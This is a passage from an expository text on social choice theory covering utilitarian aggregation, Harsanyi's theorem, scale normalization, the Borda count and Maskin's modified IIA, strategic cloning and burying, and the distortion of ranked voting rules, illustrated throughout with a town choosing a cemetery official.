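If gaps are comparable between people, little else is needed to arrive at utilitarianism. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) credits Claude d'Aspremont, Louis Gevers and Kevin Roberts with working out which rules each kind of comparison allows. In 1977 d'Aspremont and Gevers proved that if gaps are comparable but levels are not, only ranking options by total utility satisfies unrestricted domain, social ordering, IIA, equal treatment of voters and a somewhat stronger Pareto condition. Under that condition, an option ranks higher if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, and two options tie if they are equally good for each voter.

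The reasoning resembles the proof of May's theorem. Suppose that replacing x with y gives one voter 3 points and takes 3 from another. Since levels aren't comparable, it doesn't matter which of the two started out better off. If society approves of the change, equal treatment requires it also to approve of a change that takes 3 points from the first voter and gives 3 to the second. But the two changes together put everyone back where they started, so society would be ranking the starting point above itself. Disapproval leads to the same contradiction, so society must be indifferent. Any change in which gains and losses cancel out is a series of such exchanges. When the gains are larger, the surplus benefits someone and harms nobody, so the Pareto condition requires society to approve. In set II, replacing B with A gives the religious voters 360 points and takes 95 from the secular voters,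 so society must prefer A.

IIA still applies, but it no longer excludes strength of preference, because the utilities for A and B alone now show how much each voter has at stake. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) obtains a similar result without requiring equal treatment, deriving a weighted sum of utilities from comparable gaps and counterparts of Arrow's conditions. For a critic of utilitarianism, the assumption that utility levels are unknown deserves the most scrutiny. It guarantees that a point for a miserable voter counts as much as a point for a contented one, since the rule has no information that distinguishes the two.

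### Utilities from gambles

All of this assumes that utilities can be measured. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, showed how to do this using choices between gambles. A religious voter might be offered either B for certain or a gamble in which A wins with probability p and C wins otherwise. The voter will take the gamble if p is close to 1 and refuse it if p is close to 0. On a scale where A's utility is 10 and C's is 0, a voter who is indifferent when p is 80 percent has a utility of 8 for B, as in set I, and one who is indifferent at 10 percent has a utility of 1, as in set II. Voters in the two towns would therefore answer this question differently even though they hand in identical ballots.

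The method requires fairly consistent choices. The voter must be able to rank all gambles and must satisfy an independence condition, which says that mixing two gambles with the same chance of some third outcome doesn't reverse the voter's preference between them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such a voter always chooses the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. *Measure of Morality* (2025) states that these utilities are unique except for the choice of a zero point and a unit, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

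That exception matters in the cemetery town. A voter in bloc 2 has utilities of 10 for B, 9 for C and 8 for A, and would be indifferent between C for certain and an even chance of B or A. So would a voter with utilities of 10, 5 and 0. Voters' choices between gambles over the three candidates therefore show that C is halfway between the other two, but not that the secular voters hardly care who wins. These choices provide the information in the second row of Sen's table, where the impossibility still holds.

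John Harsanyi, an economist who later shared a Nobel Prize for work on game theory, nevertheless derived a utilitarian formula from such utilities in 1955. He assumed that every individual satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, that society's preferences between gambles satisfy them too, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. It follows that society's utility for an outcome x must have the form that *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) gives:

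w(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b

Here u₁ to uₙ are the individuals' utilities, a₁ to aₙ are their weights and b is a constant. Society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, so its utility can depend only on theirs. An even chance of A or B gives each individual the average of their utilities for A and B, and it must give society the average of its own. A quantity that depends only on the individuals' utilities and averages along with them must be a weighted sum of them plus a constant. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* also proves that the formula holds approximately when society departs only slightly from unanimous preferences.

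But the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Suppose gambles have been used to put the secular voters in set II on the scale of 10, 5 and 0, and each religious voter has a weight of 1. If each secular voter has a weight of one-fifth, the gaps between their scores shrink back to their size in set II, and A is the best candidate. If each has a weight of 1, B is the best. The result changes from A to B at a weight of about 0.76. Harsanyi's conditions allow either answer, so choosing between them again requires comparing one person's gains with another's.

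*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) describes a large debate over what Harsanyi's theorem means for ethics. The economist Peter Diamond raised an objection about fairness. Suppose two equally deserving people want the same indivisible thing. If their utilities and weights are equal, Harsanyi's formula assigns the same value to giving it to either person and to tossing a coin. Diamond thought society could reasonably prefer the coin, which gives both a chance. That preference would violate the independence condition, so the theorem would not apply to such a society.

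Another objection is that these utilities measure attitude to risk as well as strength of preference. Suppose B would satisfy a religious voter half as much as A would, but the voter is so afraid of ending up with C that they would give up a certain B for a gamble between A and C only if A had at least an 80 percent chance. The method then gives B an 8 instead of the 5 that matches the voter's satisfaction, and 40 such voters add an extra 120 points to B's total. Arrow complained that using these utilities to judge social outcomes would let people's tastes for gambling govern how society distributes income. He added that one could square the utilities and describe the same behavior as maximizing the expected square root of the new numbers. We can't tell from people's choices which scale measures satisfaction.

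Pearce defends the method as a reasonable guess. Suppose a gamble pays John $100 if a coin lands heads. If John satisfies the independence condition, raising this to $150 adds the same amount to his expected utility whether tails pays $50 or $200, even though the change makes the gamble riskier in the first case and safer in the second. He therefore seems to have no attitude to risk apart from how much the outcomes matter to him. People who love or hate suspense for its own sake would violate the condition. On that view, B is worth an 8 to the cautious religious voter and the 5 is a mistake, though none of the voter's choices could show whether this is right.

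Gerasimou (2020), in *Intensinist Social Welfare and Ordinal Intensity-Efficient Allocations*, compares the gaps between options directly by asking people whether they prefer a to b more than they prefer c to d. Their answers rank the gaps without gambles or numbers, so attitudes to risk can't distort the ranking. To compare people, Gerasimou assumes that when two people's lists are equally long, the one who ranks a gap higher has the stronger preference. But everyone's largest gap is at the top of their own list, even if they barely care about the options.

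### Stretching every scale to the same length

Normalization makes a similar assumption with numbers. It stretches each voter's utilities so that the favorite candidate gets 10 and the least-liked gets 0. Set I already has this form. In set II, the secular voters' scales run only from 8 to 10, and stretching them gives:

| Voters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 religious (bloc 1) | 10 | 1 | 0 |
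| 35 secular (bloc 2) | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 25 secular (bloc 3) | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 400 | 515 | 425 |

B replaces A as the best candidate because every gap between a secular voter's scores is now five times as large. The method assumes that the difference between the best and worst candidate matters equally to everyone, which is false in the cemetery town. The only remaining information about strength of preference is where each voter places the candidates in between. With two candidates there are none in between, so each voter gives one candidate 10 and the other 0, and the majority's choice always has the higher total.

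Other ways of equalizing the scales can elect someone else. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, notes that computer scientists who study voting and the division of goods commonly make each person's utilities add up to one, often citing only earlier work or a reason or two. Macías does the same and concludes that honest voters would make social choice trivial, but adding up utilities is trivial only after someone has decided how to make them comparable. In set II, dividing each voter's utilities by their sum gives A about 54 points, B 25 and C 21, so A wins. The result also depends on where each scale starts. Utilities of 10, 9 and 8 express the same preferences between gambles as 2, 1 and 0, but if the secular voters report 2, 1 and 0, A's lead over B falls from 29 points to one.

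Macías cites Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens for the method, but they equalized the distance from worst to best, as in the table above. In 1999 they gave this version, which they called relative utilitarianism, its best-known defense. They derived the equal ranges instead of assuming that everyone has equally much at stake. They started from preferences between gambles and set conditions on how society should combine them, including equal treatment of individuals. The most distinctive condition, which *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) adapted, concerns redundant alternatives. If everyone regards an option as equivalent to the same gamble over the remaining options, removing it should not change how society ranks the rest.

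This condition is much weaker than IIA, and *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) reaches the same rule by relaxing IIA. It also notes that Dhillon and Mertens's theorem doesn't cover cases in which some individuals have identical or opposite preferences. The town is such a case because it has three blocs of identical voters, although one can still apply the rule there.

Because the rule violates IIA, a candidate with no chance of winning can change the result. If D joins the race in set II and every voter's utility for D is 0, the secular voters' scales run from 0 to 10 without stretching. A then gets 880, B 615 and C 565, so A wins instead of B, who wins without D in the race. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that Arrow saw in 1951 that adding or removing such options can make a difference.

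Dhillon and Mertens proposed fixing the scale in advance. As *Quantifying Inefficiency* quotes them, the set of alternatives should be broad enough to include each person's best and worst in a "universal" set, not just the options under consideration. D's entry then changes nothing, because the scale already included outcomes as bad as D. If the town's universal set includes decisions that matter as much to the secular voters as the cemetery does to the religious ones, the secular voters' preference for B over A takes up only a small part of their scale, and A wins. But someone has to decide what belongs in the set. Adding an outcome that only the religious voters dread would shrink the gaps between all the other outcomes on their scale, and if it were terrible enough, B would win again.

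## Inferring strength of preference from rankings

Every way of equalizing voters' scales requires each voter's utility for each candidate. The Borda count needs only rankings, because in effect it gives all voters the same evenly spaced utilities. With three candidates, these are 2, 1 and 0. The more candidates a voter ranks between two others, the larger the assumed gap between those two.

In the town, A scores 80, B 135 and C 85 under both sets of utilities, because the ballots are the same. Each of the 40 religious voters ranks A one place above B, which gives A a 40-point advantage over B in that bloc. Each of the 35 voters in bloc 2 ranks B two places above A, and each of the 25 voters in bloc 3 ranks B one place above A, so B has a 95-point advantage among secular voters. In set II, the secular voters would gain exactly 95 points from B's victory, but the religious voters would lose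 360, nine times their 40-point margin in the count. In set I, the secular voters would gain 575 points and the religious voters would lose 80. The count underestimates both figures, but B is still the right winner.

The economist Eric Maskin thinks that guesses based on rankings are the best available measure of how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2024), he argues that anyone can check whether a voter prefers x to y by offering a choice between them, but that no similar test shows how strong the preference is, since choices between gambles reflect attitudes to risk. Voters who report utilities also have a reason to exaggerate even when only two candidates stand, while voters who rank candidates have a reason to misreport only when there are three or more.

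### Maskin's modified condition

Maskin starts by showing what IIA is good for. He imagines a Republican primary in which 40 percent of voters rank Trump first, Kasich second and Rubio third; 25 percent rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump; and 35 percent rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Sixty percent prefer Kasich to Trump, but Trump wins under plurality because Rubio takes first-choice votes that Kasich needs. If the 25 percent switched to Kasich, Trump, Rubio, Kasich would be first on 60 percent of the ballots and second on the rest, so any reasonable rule would rank him above Trump. The switch doesn't change how any voter orders those two, so a rule that satisfies IIA must also rank Kasich above Trump in the original election.

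In another of Maskin's examples, IIA is harder to defend. Suppose that 45 percent of voters rank x, z, y and 55 percent rank y, x, z. Per hundred voters, x gets 145 Borda points, y gets 110 and z gets 45. If the 45 percent instead rank x, y, z, then y gets 155 points and x still has 145. The order of x and y flips although no voter has changed which of the two they prefer, which violates IIA. But z takes no first-choice votes from anyone. Maskin treats z's position as evidence that the 45 percent see a bigger difference between x and y in the first case than in the second.

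To make this precise, he imagines an outside observer who regards a voter's utilities u(x), u(y) and u(z) as random draws from an unknown distribution. The observer can't tell the candidates apart in advance, so swapping their names changes none of the probabilities. Statisticians call this property exchangeability. It follows that the expected gap between x and y is larger when z lies between them:

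E[ |u(x) − u(y)|, given that z is between x and y ] > E[ |u(x) − u(y)|, given that z is not between x and y ]

To prove it, take any three different utilities, say 10, 7 and 0. By exchangeability, all six ways of assigning them to x, y and z are equally likely. If z is in the middle, x and y have 10 and 0, a gap of 10. If z is at the bottom, they have 10 and 7, a gap of 3. If z is at the top, they have 7 and 0, a gap of 7. Whatever the three numbers are, the gap is largest when z is in the middle, so the average gap is also largest in that case.

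The two smaller gaps always add up to the large one, so they average half of it. With three candidates, the expected gap is therefore exactly twice as large when z is in the middle, which gives some support to the Borda count's awarding two points for two places. But exchangeability doesn't determine whether the step from first to second place tends to be larger than the step from second to third, so, as Maskin notes, the observer can't compare the gap when z is below both candidates with the gap when z is above both.

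Maskin therefore replaces IIA with a weaker condition, modified IIA. It requires society to rank x and y the same way in two profiles if every voter ranks them in the same order, with the same number of candidates between them, in both. The Marginal Revolution post *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* suggests the name "middle IIA", since a third candidate z may affect the order of x and y only by moving into or out of the middle, between x and y.

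Plurality violates even this weaker condition. When the 25 percent who support Rubio in the primary move him from first place to last, they never place him between Kasich and Trump, so the order of those two should not change, but it does. Instant-runoff voting violates the condition too. If Rubio's supporters are 35 percent and Kasich's are 25 percent, Kasich is eliminated first and Trump beats Rubio. If Rubio's supporters instead rank him last, Kasich wins in the first round with 60 percent.

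Maskin concludes that modified IIA rules out spoilers, but he defines a spoiler narrowly, as a candidate who changes the result by moving from the bottom of some ballots to the top. In the example with 45 and 55 percent, y would beat x if z didn't run, but x wins the Borda count when z does, so z is a spoiler by the usual definition. Marginal Revolution's claim that the Borda count both measures intensity and avoids spoilers is true only under Maskin's narrower definition of a spoiler.

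### Why only the Borda count is left

Maskin proved that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies modified IIA together with six other conditions. Four of them are Arrow's unrestricted domain and versions of May's anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness for any number of candidates. The other two are:

- Ranking consistency: if separate groups of voters would each produce the same ranking, without ties, the candidate at the top of it also comes first when the groups vote together.
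- Continuity: as voters gradually change their ballots, the result can't go from x ahead of y to y ahead of x without passing through a tie.

The theorem assumes that no voter is indifferent between candidates and that the electorate is large enough to treat as a continuum. Nearly every standard method satisfies the six conditions other than modified IIA. Instant-runoff, for example, violates only modified IIA.

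The central step of the proof uses a majority cycle. Suppose that a third of the voters rank x, y, z, a third rank y, z, x and a third rank z, x, y. If society ranked x above y, then by neutrality, renaming x as y, y as z and z as x would put y above z. Renaming them again would put z above x. But each renaming only changes which voters cast which ballots, so by anonymity all three results would have to hold in the same election. Society's ranking would then be circular, so x and y must tie.

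In that election, two-thirds of the voters rank x one place above y, and one-third rank y two places above x. By modified IIA, x and y must tie in every election with these proportions. If more than two-thirds rank x just above y and the others still rank y two places above x, positive responsiveness makes x win. The Borda count gives exactly these results. For all other profiles, Maskin splits any election where two candidates have equal Borda scores into symmetrical pieces like this one, then recombines them using ranking consistency and continuity.

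This step also explains why, as Borda found, a candidate needs more than two-thirds of the first places to be sure of winning his count. One voter who ranks y two places above x cancels out two voters who rank x one place above y. Maskin points out that none of his conditions involves comparisons between people, and that this two-to-one weighting emerges only when the conditions are combined. The theorem therefore shows what follows from treating equal distances on different ballots alike, but not that those distances represent equal stakes for the voters.

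With three candidates, the theorem needs ranking consistency. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) constructs another rule that satisfies all the other conditions. The rule sorts ballots into two groups by the circular order of the candidates. The rankings x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y form one group, and their reverses form the other. For each group, the rule calculates the Borda margin between two candidates and multiplies it by 2 plus the group's share of the electorate.

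Gendler's example has 31 voters. Nineteen rank x one place above y, eight rank y two places above x, and four rank y one place above x. On the Borda count, y beats x by one point, because y gains 16 points from the eight voters and 4 from the four, against x's 19. But the 19 and the eight belong to the same group, where x leads by 3, and the other four form a second group, where y leads by 4. Gendler's rule multiplies the larger group's margin by about 2.87 and the smaller group's by about 2.13, so x wins with about 8.6 to y's 8.5.

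Gendler calls this way of combining the groups pathological, and it works only with three candidates. In *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda*, Gendler (2024) proved that with four or more candidates and a finite number of voters, only three rules satisfy unrestricted domain, anonymity, neutrality and modified IIA. They are the Borda count, its reverse, and the rule that always ties all the candidates. Of these, only the Borda count respects unanimous preferences. The result doesn't need ranking consistency, continuity or a continuum of voters, so the case for the Borda count depends almost entirely on modified IIA.

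### An average is not a voter

Maskin's inequality compares averages, and it can be false for actual voters. In set II, the 35 voters of bloc 2 place C between B and A and have a gap of 2 between B and A. The 40 religious voters place nobody between A and B but have a gap of 9. Inferring a larger gap from the presence of a candidate in between is therefore wrong for most of the town.

That doesn't refute the inequality, because the observer in Maskin's argument knows nothing about the candidates. Maskin defends this assumption by pointing out that a society usually chooses its voting rule long before it knows who will run. Even if some later elections are lopsided, no particular candidate is more likely than another to benefit. This is a good reason for a society writing a constitution to prefer the Borda count to a rule that ignores the middle of the ballot, but a weaker reason to trust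 the result of a particular election once people know the candidates. The town clerk knows that the official will run a cemetery that only the religious families use, which is better evidence about the gap between A and B than C's position on the ballots.

In set II, the Borda count goes wrong mainly because one place on the ballot represents more utility for religious voters than for secular voters, not because the utilities are unevenly spaced. The secular voters' utilities of 10, 9 and 8 are already even. If the religious voters' utilities were even too, at 10, 5 and 0, A's total would still be 880 and B's would be 775, and the Borda count would still elect the wrong candidate by the utilitarian measure. One place on a religious voter's ballot would then be worth 5 points of utility, while one place on a secular voter's ballot is worth 1. Exchangeability makes the candidates alike in advance,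 but not the voters. Nitzan and Nitzan, in *Balancing Democracy*, object that the utilities behind the Borda count take an arbitrary form, depend only on rank and are the same for every voter.

Nitzan and Nitzan nevertheless use Borda scores to estimate how much is lost when majority rule ignores intensity. When the two methods disagree about a pair of candidates, the loss under majority rule is the Borda winner's lead as a share of that candidate's score. The loss under the Borda count is the majority's lead over the minority as a share of the majority. In Maskin's example, x has 145 Borda points and y has 110, but 55 percent of voters prefer y. The loss is 35/145, or 24 percent, under majority rule and 10/55, or 18 percent, under the Borda count. The Borda count does better in this case, but Nitzan and Nitzan found that majority rule has the lower expected loss over all possible profiles.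 By the same kind of comparison, plurality does better than majority rule. Their result depends on how likely they assume each profile to be and on giving majority preference and intensity equal importance. It also takes Borda scores as the measure of intensity, so it can't show whether they measure intensity well.

### Near-copies

The number of candidates between two others depends on who decided to run. Suppose that the religious side of the town nominates D, a candidate much like A whom every voter ranks just below A, and then E, whom every voter ranks just below D. Nobody changes their mind about A, B or C. With more candidates, each place is still worth one point more than the place below it, and the scores are:

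| Candidates | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 80 | 135 | 85 | | |
| A, B, C, D | 180 | 195 | 145 | 80 | |
| A, B, C, D, E | 280 | 255 | 205 | 180 | 80 |

With both near-copies in the race, A wins, although 60 of the 100 voters still prefer both B and C to A. The religious voters now rank A three places above B instead of one, but the candidates in between, D and E, are almost the same as A, so the extra places are not evidence of a stronger preference. The Borda count never elects a Condorcet loser, but A is no longer one because it beats D and E head to head. Near-copies might split A's vote and hurt the religious side under plurality, whereas a side gains by running more candidates under the Borda count.

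Exchangeability fails here because the people who nominate D and E know which candidates are alike. John Q (2004), in *The Borda voting system is fatally defective*, considers this a fatal flaw unless someone restricts who may run. In his example, 60 Red voters want R1 and 40 Blue voters want B1. The Blues add B2, whom everyone likes a little less than B1, and B1 wins by 20 points. The Reds can respond by splitting their second places equally between the two Blue candidates, and R1 then wins by 10 points even if the Blues all rank the same one first. But if the electorate is split 54 to 46, this tactic fails and the Blues win. The Reds could run a second candidate, but then the Blues could run a third. Any procedure that limits nominations to prevent this escalation amounts, in John Q's view, to a first round of voting.

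Lagerspetz (2013), in *Intensity comparisons, the Borda rule and democratic theory*, reports Gerry Mackie's doubt that anyone could exploit this in practice, since manipulators would need to know voters' exact rankings, including where they would place the extra candidates. Lagerspetz replies that manipulators only need to find candidates whom people generally see as copies. He cites a calculation that in Borda elections with three candidates, cloning could change the result more than 40 percent of the time, and about 62 percent of the time in large electorates. He also describes a simulation by Sverker Härd that distributed seats in the Swedish parliament in proportion to Borda points. Many seats moved from the Social Democrats to small non-socialist parties. Lagerspetz thinks this happened because the non-socialist side had more parties, so the same voters' lower preferences earned points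 for several of them.

### Burying

Voters can also create misleading gaps by moving a strong rival down their ballots, which is called burying. In the earlier example, 51 voters rank A, B, C and 49 rank B, C, A, and the Borda count elects B with 149 points to A's 102. If the 51 instead write A, C, B, then A still has 102 points but B falls to 98 and C rises to 100, so A wins. The 51 now seem to have a strong preference for A over B, but they have only moved C between them.

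Burying can backfire. If the town's 40 religious voters bury B by ranking the candidates A, C, B, then B drops to 95 points, C rises to 125, and the candidate they like least wins. In set I, total utility would fall from 895 to 565. The tactic works best when the candidate who moves up has no chance of winning, which gives parties another reason to nominate weak candidates.

Something like this happened in Kiribati, a Pacific island state where the legislature uses a form of the Borda count to choose candidates for a popular presidential election. According to Lagerspetz, citing Benjamin Reilly's account, each member ranked four of eight candidates in 1991. Two of the eight were dummies, whom members put in the lower places to avoid giving points to serious rivals of their favorites, and two of the most popular candidates failed to reach the final election. This is a single case, and members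 of a small legislature can coordinate far more easily than a mass electorate.

No ranked method is entirely safe from insincere voting. Salles recounts in *Michael Dummett on Social Choice and Voting* that the British philosopher Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson suggested this in 1961, and that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved it in the 1970s. With three or more candidates who could each win, any rule that always picks one winner from the rankings either sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting their preferences or lets one voter decide every result.

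The Borda count appears especially easy to manipulate. *Non-manipulable domains for the Borda count* shows that, under certain technical assumptions, honest voting is safe only if voters are limited to at most as many rankings as there are candidates. With three candidates, that allows only three of the six possible rankings, and Maskin notes that these must form a cycle. Duncan Black's requirement that voters fit on a left-right line wouldn't be enough. But Marginal Revolution reports that the mathematician Donald Saari found the Borda count to be among the least manipulable methods by some reasonable measures. How vulnerable it looks therefore depends partly on whether one asks when manipulation is impossible or how often it would succeed.

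### Dummett's defense

Salles names Dummett and Saari as two major advocates of using the Borda count in actual elections, but they defend it differently. Dummett thought that majority rule is justified only as a rough guide to people's total satisfaction. In 1984 he wrote that it was more reasonable to maximize everyone's total satisfaction than to please as many people as possible. He accepted that the gaps in preference between successive candidates on a voter's ballot may be large or small. But since no general rule could determine which were large and which small, he concluded that the only reasonable assumption was that they are all equal.

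Lagerspetz objects that not knowing the sizes of the gaps doesn't justify treating them as equal. In the 51 to 49 example, suppose the majority's utilities for A, B and C are 10, 1 and 0, while the minority's utilities for B, C and A are 10, 9 and 8. The majority thinks anyone but A would be a disaster, and the minority would hardly mind A. A's total utility is 902 and B's is 541, but the Borda count elects B. Plurality, which in effect assumes that only the gap below a voter's first choice matters, elects A. By 1997 Dummett himself was recommending a different scale, with six points for a party's first place, two for a second and one for a third. That may be a better guess in some elections, but rankings don't show which scale fits.

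Dummett (1998), in *The Borda count and agenda manipulation*, also accepted part of the objection about near-copies. He didn't much fear that anyone would use them strategically, but he thought they exposed a defect in the count, which treats every step on the ballot as equal and so penalizes a candidate for being unlike the others. He proposed two ways of adjusting the distances between candidates according to how different they seem to voters, judging by the rankings. In the town, D is always next to A, which suggests that the step between them should count for less. In his examples, the revised scores often undid the effect of a near-copy, though not always, and he questioned whether it was desirable to undo it altogether.

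### Saari's symmetries

Saari's main argument starts from groups of ballots that, in his view, should cancel out, and it doesn't depend on measuring strength of preference. If one voter ranks x, y, z and another ranks z, y, x, their ballots are exact opposites and together should not affect the result. Three ballots ranking x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y should not affect it either, since each candidate has one first place, one second and one last.

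The Borda count is the only scoring rule that respects both kinds of cancellation. If a rule gives one point for first place, s for second and none for third, every candidate in the cycle gets 1 + s, so the cycle is a tie under every scoring rule. The two opposite ballots give x and z one point each and y 2s, so they cancel only if s is one half, as in the Borda count. With majority comparisons between pairs, opposite ballots cancel but cycles don't.

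Suppose five voters rank x, y, z and three rank y, x, z. Both majority rule and the Borda count pick x. Nine more voters then arrive. Three rank x, z, y, three rank z, y, x and three rank y, x, z. Their rankings form a perfect cycle, but six of them prefer y to x. Now y beats x by 9 to 8 and z by 11 to 6, so y is the Condorcet winner. Under the Borda count, x still wins, because the newcomers give each candidate nine points. Saari thinks that a group with no collective favorite should not be able to change the winner. He adds that pairwise totals discard the information that each voter has a consistent ranking. The same totals could come from voters whose own preferences are cyclic.

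A supporter of majority rule can answer that the nine newcomers are tied over who is best of the three but not over whether y is better than x. Once the other voters have put z out of contention, the six who prefer y can reasonably complain if their votes count for nothing. Treating the nine ballots as cancelling out assumes that three voters who rank x two places above y balance six who rank y one place above x. This is the Borda exchange rate again, so anyone who doubts that rate will not find the symmetry compelling.

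Lagerspetz finds Saari's argument brilliant but thinks it overlooks how voting differs from other ways of combining information, such as engineering tests. In voting, the choice of rule affects who runs and how people fill in their ballots. He also gives an example in which seven voters produce Borda scores of 8 for a, 7 for b and 6 for c. Adding a candidate whom every voter ranks below c changes these scores to 11, 12 and 13, which reverses the order of the three. Saari knew that changing the set of candidates could have strange effects. *The Borda dictionary* (Saari, 1990) characterizes every combination of Borda rankings that one profile can produce as candidates enter or leave. With four candidates, each combination covers 11 possible contests, one for every set of two or more candidates.

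In 1995 Saari proposed a condition much like modified IIA, which lets the number of candidates ranked between two others affect the order of those two. Lagerspetz considers Arrow's condition too strong, since it can exclude relevant information, and Saari's too weak, since it allows irrelevant information to decide the result. Majority comparisons can change when a group of voters whose ballots tie is added, and Borda scores can change when a candidate with no chance of winning enters. Lagerspetz says he can't decide which kind of arbitrariness bothers him more.

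## How much welfare ranked ballots can lose

Since rankings don't show strength of preference, any ranked method will sometimes elect a candidate who doesn't have the highest total utility. *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting* (Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2006) proposed a measure of how large the loss can be. The paper was concerned with software agents, which usually have exact utilities but may have to vote with rankings. Later work applies the measure to electorates of any kind.

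In the town, a ranked rule must pick the same winner under both sets of utilities. If it picks A, total utility under set I is 400 instead of 895, so the best possible total is 2.24 times the actual one. If it picks B, nothing is lost under set I, but the total under set II is 615 instead of 880, a factor of 1.43. If it picks C, the factor is nearly 1.6 under either set. A clerk who knew only that one of the two sets was correct, and who wanted to limit the worst possible loss, would choose B.

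A lottery would limit the loss further. If A wins with 35 percent probability and B wins otherwise, average total utility is about 722 under set I and 708 under set II, and the loss is a factor of 1.24 in both cases.

The distortion of a voting rule is the largest factor of this kind that can occur in any election:

distortion = maximum of (highest total utility of any candidate ÷ total utility of the winner)

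The maximum covers every possible profile of rankings and every set of utilities that fits it.

### Utilities that add up to one

Without a limit on utilities, every ranked rule that doesn't use lotteries would have infinite distortion, because the losing side could care more than the winning side by any factor. Researchers therefore usually assume that each voter's utilities are zero or more and add up to 1, one of the ways of equalizing scales discussed earlier.

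Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues proved in *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026) that in the worst case each voter then likes their top few candidates equally and gets nothing from the rest. This makes the town's largest possible loss easy to work out. If A wins, the worst case is that the religious voters value all three candidates equally, the 35 care only about B, and the 25 like C and B equally. A's total is then 13.3 and B's is 60.8, which is 4.56 times as much. If B wins, the worst case is that the religious voters care only about A, the 25 care only about C, and B's supporters value all three equally. B's total is then 11.7 and A's is 51.7, which is 4.43 times as much. If C wins, another candidate's total can be 7.6 times C's. By this measure B is the safest choice, but barely safer than A, whom 60 of the 100 voters rank last.

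Plurality can lose only a limited amount of welfare for any given number of candidates. Suppose n voters choose among m candidates, and each voter's utilities sum to 1. The plurality winner has at least n/m first places, since that is the average per candidate. Each voter who ranks the winner first has a utility of at least 1/m for the winner, because a voter's favorite can't be worth less than the average candidate. The winner's total utility is therefore at least n/m². No candidate's total can exceed n, so the best candidate's total is at most m² times the winner's.

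No other ranked rule does much better unless it uses a lottery. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, a survey by Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), proves this with a construction. Suppose that 800 voters choose among ten candidates. Eight candidates have 100 first places each, and the other two, Y and Z, have none. The supporters of four of the eight all rank Y second, and the supporters of the other four all rank Z second. If the rule elects Y or Z, every voter may care only about their first choice, so the winner may be worth nothing to anyone. If the rule elects one of the eight, say one whose supporters rank Y second, those 100 supporters may value all ten candidates equally, at 0.1 each, and nobody else may value the winner at all, for a total of 10. The 400 voters who rank Z second may value Z as much as their favorite, at 0.5 each, so Z's total is 210, including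 10 from the winner's supporters. The loss is then a factor of 21, and with m candidates it is about a quarter of m².

In small elections the exact limits are well below m². Ebadian and colleagues searched for the best scoring rule, and also for the best way to use such a rule's points in a lottery, where each candidate's chance of winning is proportional to their score:

| Candidates | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
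|---|---|---|---|---|
| m² | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Best scoring rule | 3 | 5.5 | 8.3 | 11.4 |
| Best scoring rule as a lottery | 1.5 | 1.87 | 2.19 | 2.47 |

With three candidates, the best scoring rule they found is plurality. Its worst case is a three-way tie broken in favor of x. Each of 90 voters has one point of value to divide among the candidates. Of these voters, 30 rank x first but value all three equally, 30 value only y, and 30 rank z first but value y just as much and x not at all. The totals are 10 points for x and 55 for y.

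Lotteries do much better because no single arrangement of utilities is bad for every candidate who might win. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) proved that the best possible lottery loses welfare by a factor that grows only with the square root of the number of candidates. But this factor is based on average welfare over many draws, so a town that elects one official with a single draw could lose more.

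### Why the Borda count does worse than plurality

The loss by this measure has no limit under the Borda count or under Copeland's method, which elects the candidate who wins the most head-to-head contests. Suppose 34 voters rank A first, 33 rank C first, 33 rank D first, and all 100 rank B second. B wins under both methods, with 200 Borda points to at most 168 for anyone else, and beats every rival head to head by about two to one. But if the voters care only about their first choices, B's total utility is zero and the loss is infinite. Plurality elects A. Each of A's 34 supporters must have a utility of at least a quarter for A, so A's total is at least 8.5 and the loss can't exceed a factor of 12.

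*Distortion in Online Voting* (Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) applies the same reasoning to elections where candidates arrive one at a time. Any rule that can elect a candidate whom no voter ranks first has unlimited distortion, however much of the ranking it uses.

This is the center squeeze again, and distortion seems to support those who distrust candidates with few first choices, but only because of one extreme possibility. If the same 100 voters like their second choice as much as their first, B's total is 50 and A's is 17. Plurality then loses a factor of nearly 3, and the Borda count loses nothing. Distortion can't account for how likely either case is.

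### Voters and candidates as points

Another version of the measure places voters and candidates in a space and has voters rank the candidates by distance, as in McCune and Wilson's simulations. Distortion is then the winner's total distance from all voters divided by the smallest such total for any candidate. The space can have any number of dimensions, and its distances need only satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that a route through a third point is never shorter than the direct one.

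Even with two candidates, a rule that avoids lotteries can't guarantee a factor below 3. Suppose A and B are two miles apart and the vote is tied at 50 to 50. If the rule elects A, B's 50 supporters may live at B's location, while A's supporters live halfway between the two, or a few inches closer to A. The voters' distances to A then add up to 50 × 2 + 50 × 1 = 150 miles, about three times the 50-mile total for B. If the rule elects B, the mirror image of this arrangement gives the same ratio.

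Researchers took several years to find a rule that guarantees a factor of 3 for any number of candidates. Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah found the first, and Kizilkaya and Kempe later found a much simpler one called Plurality Veto (Seddighin 2026, *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates*). Each voter places a token on their favorite candidate. Then, one at a time and in any order, each voter removes a token from the candidate they like least among those who still have any. The candidate with the last token wins.

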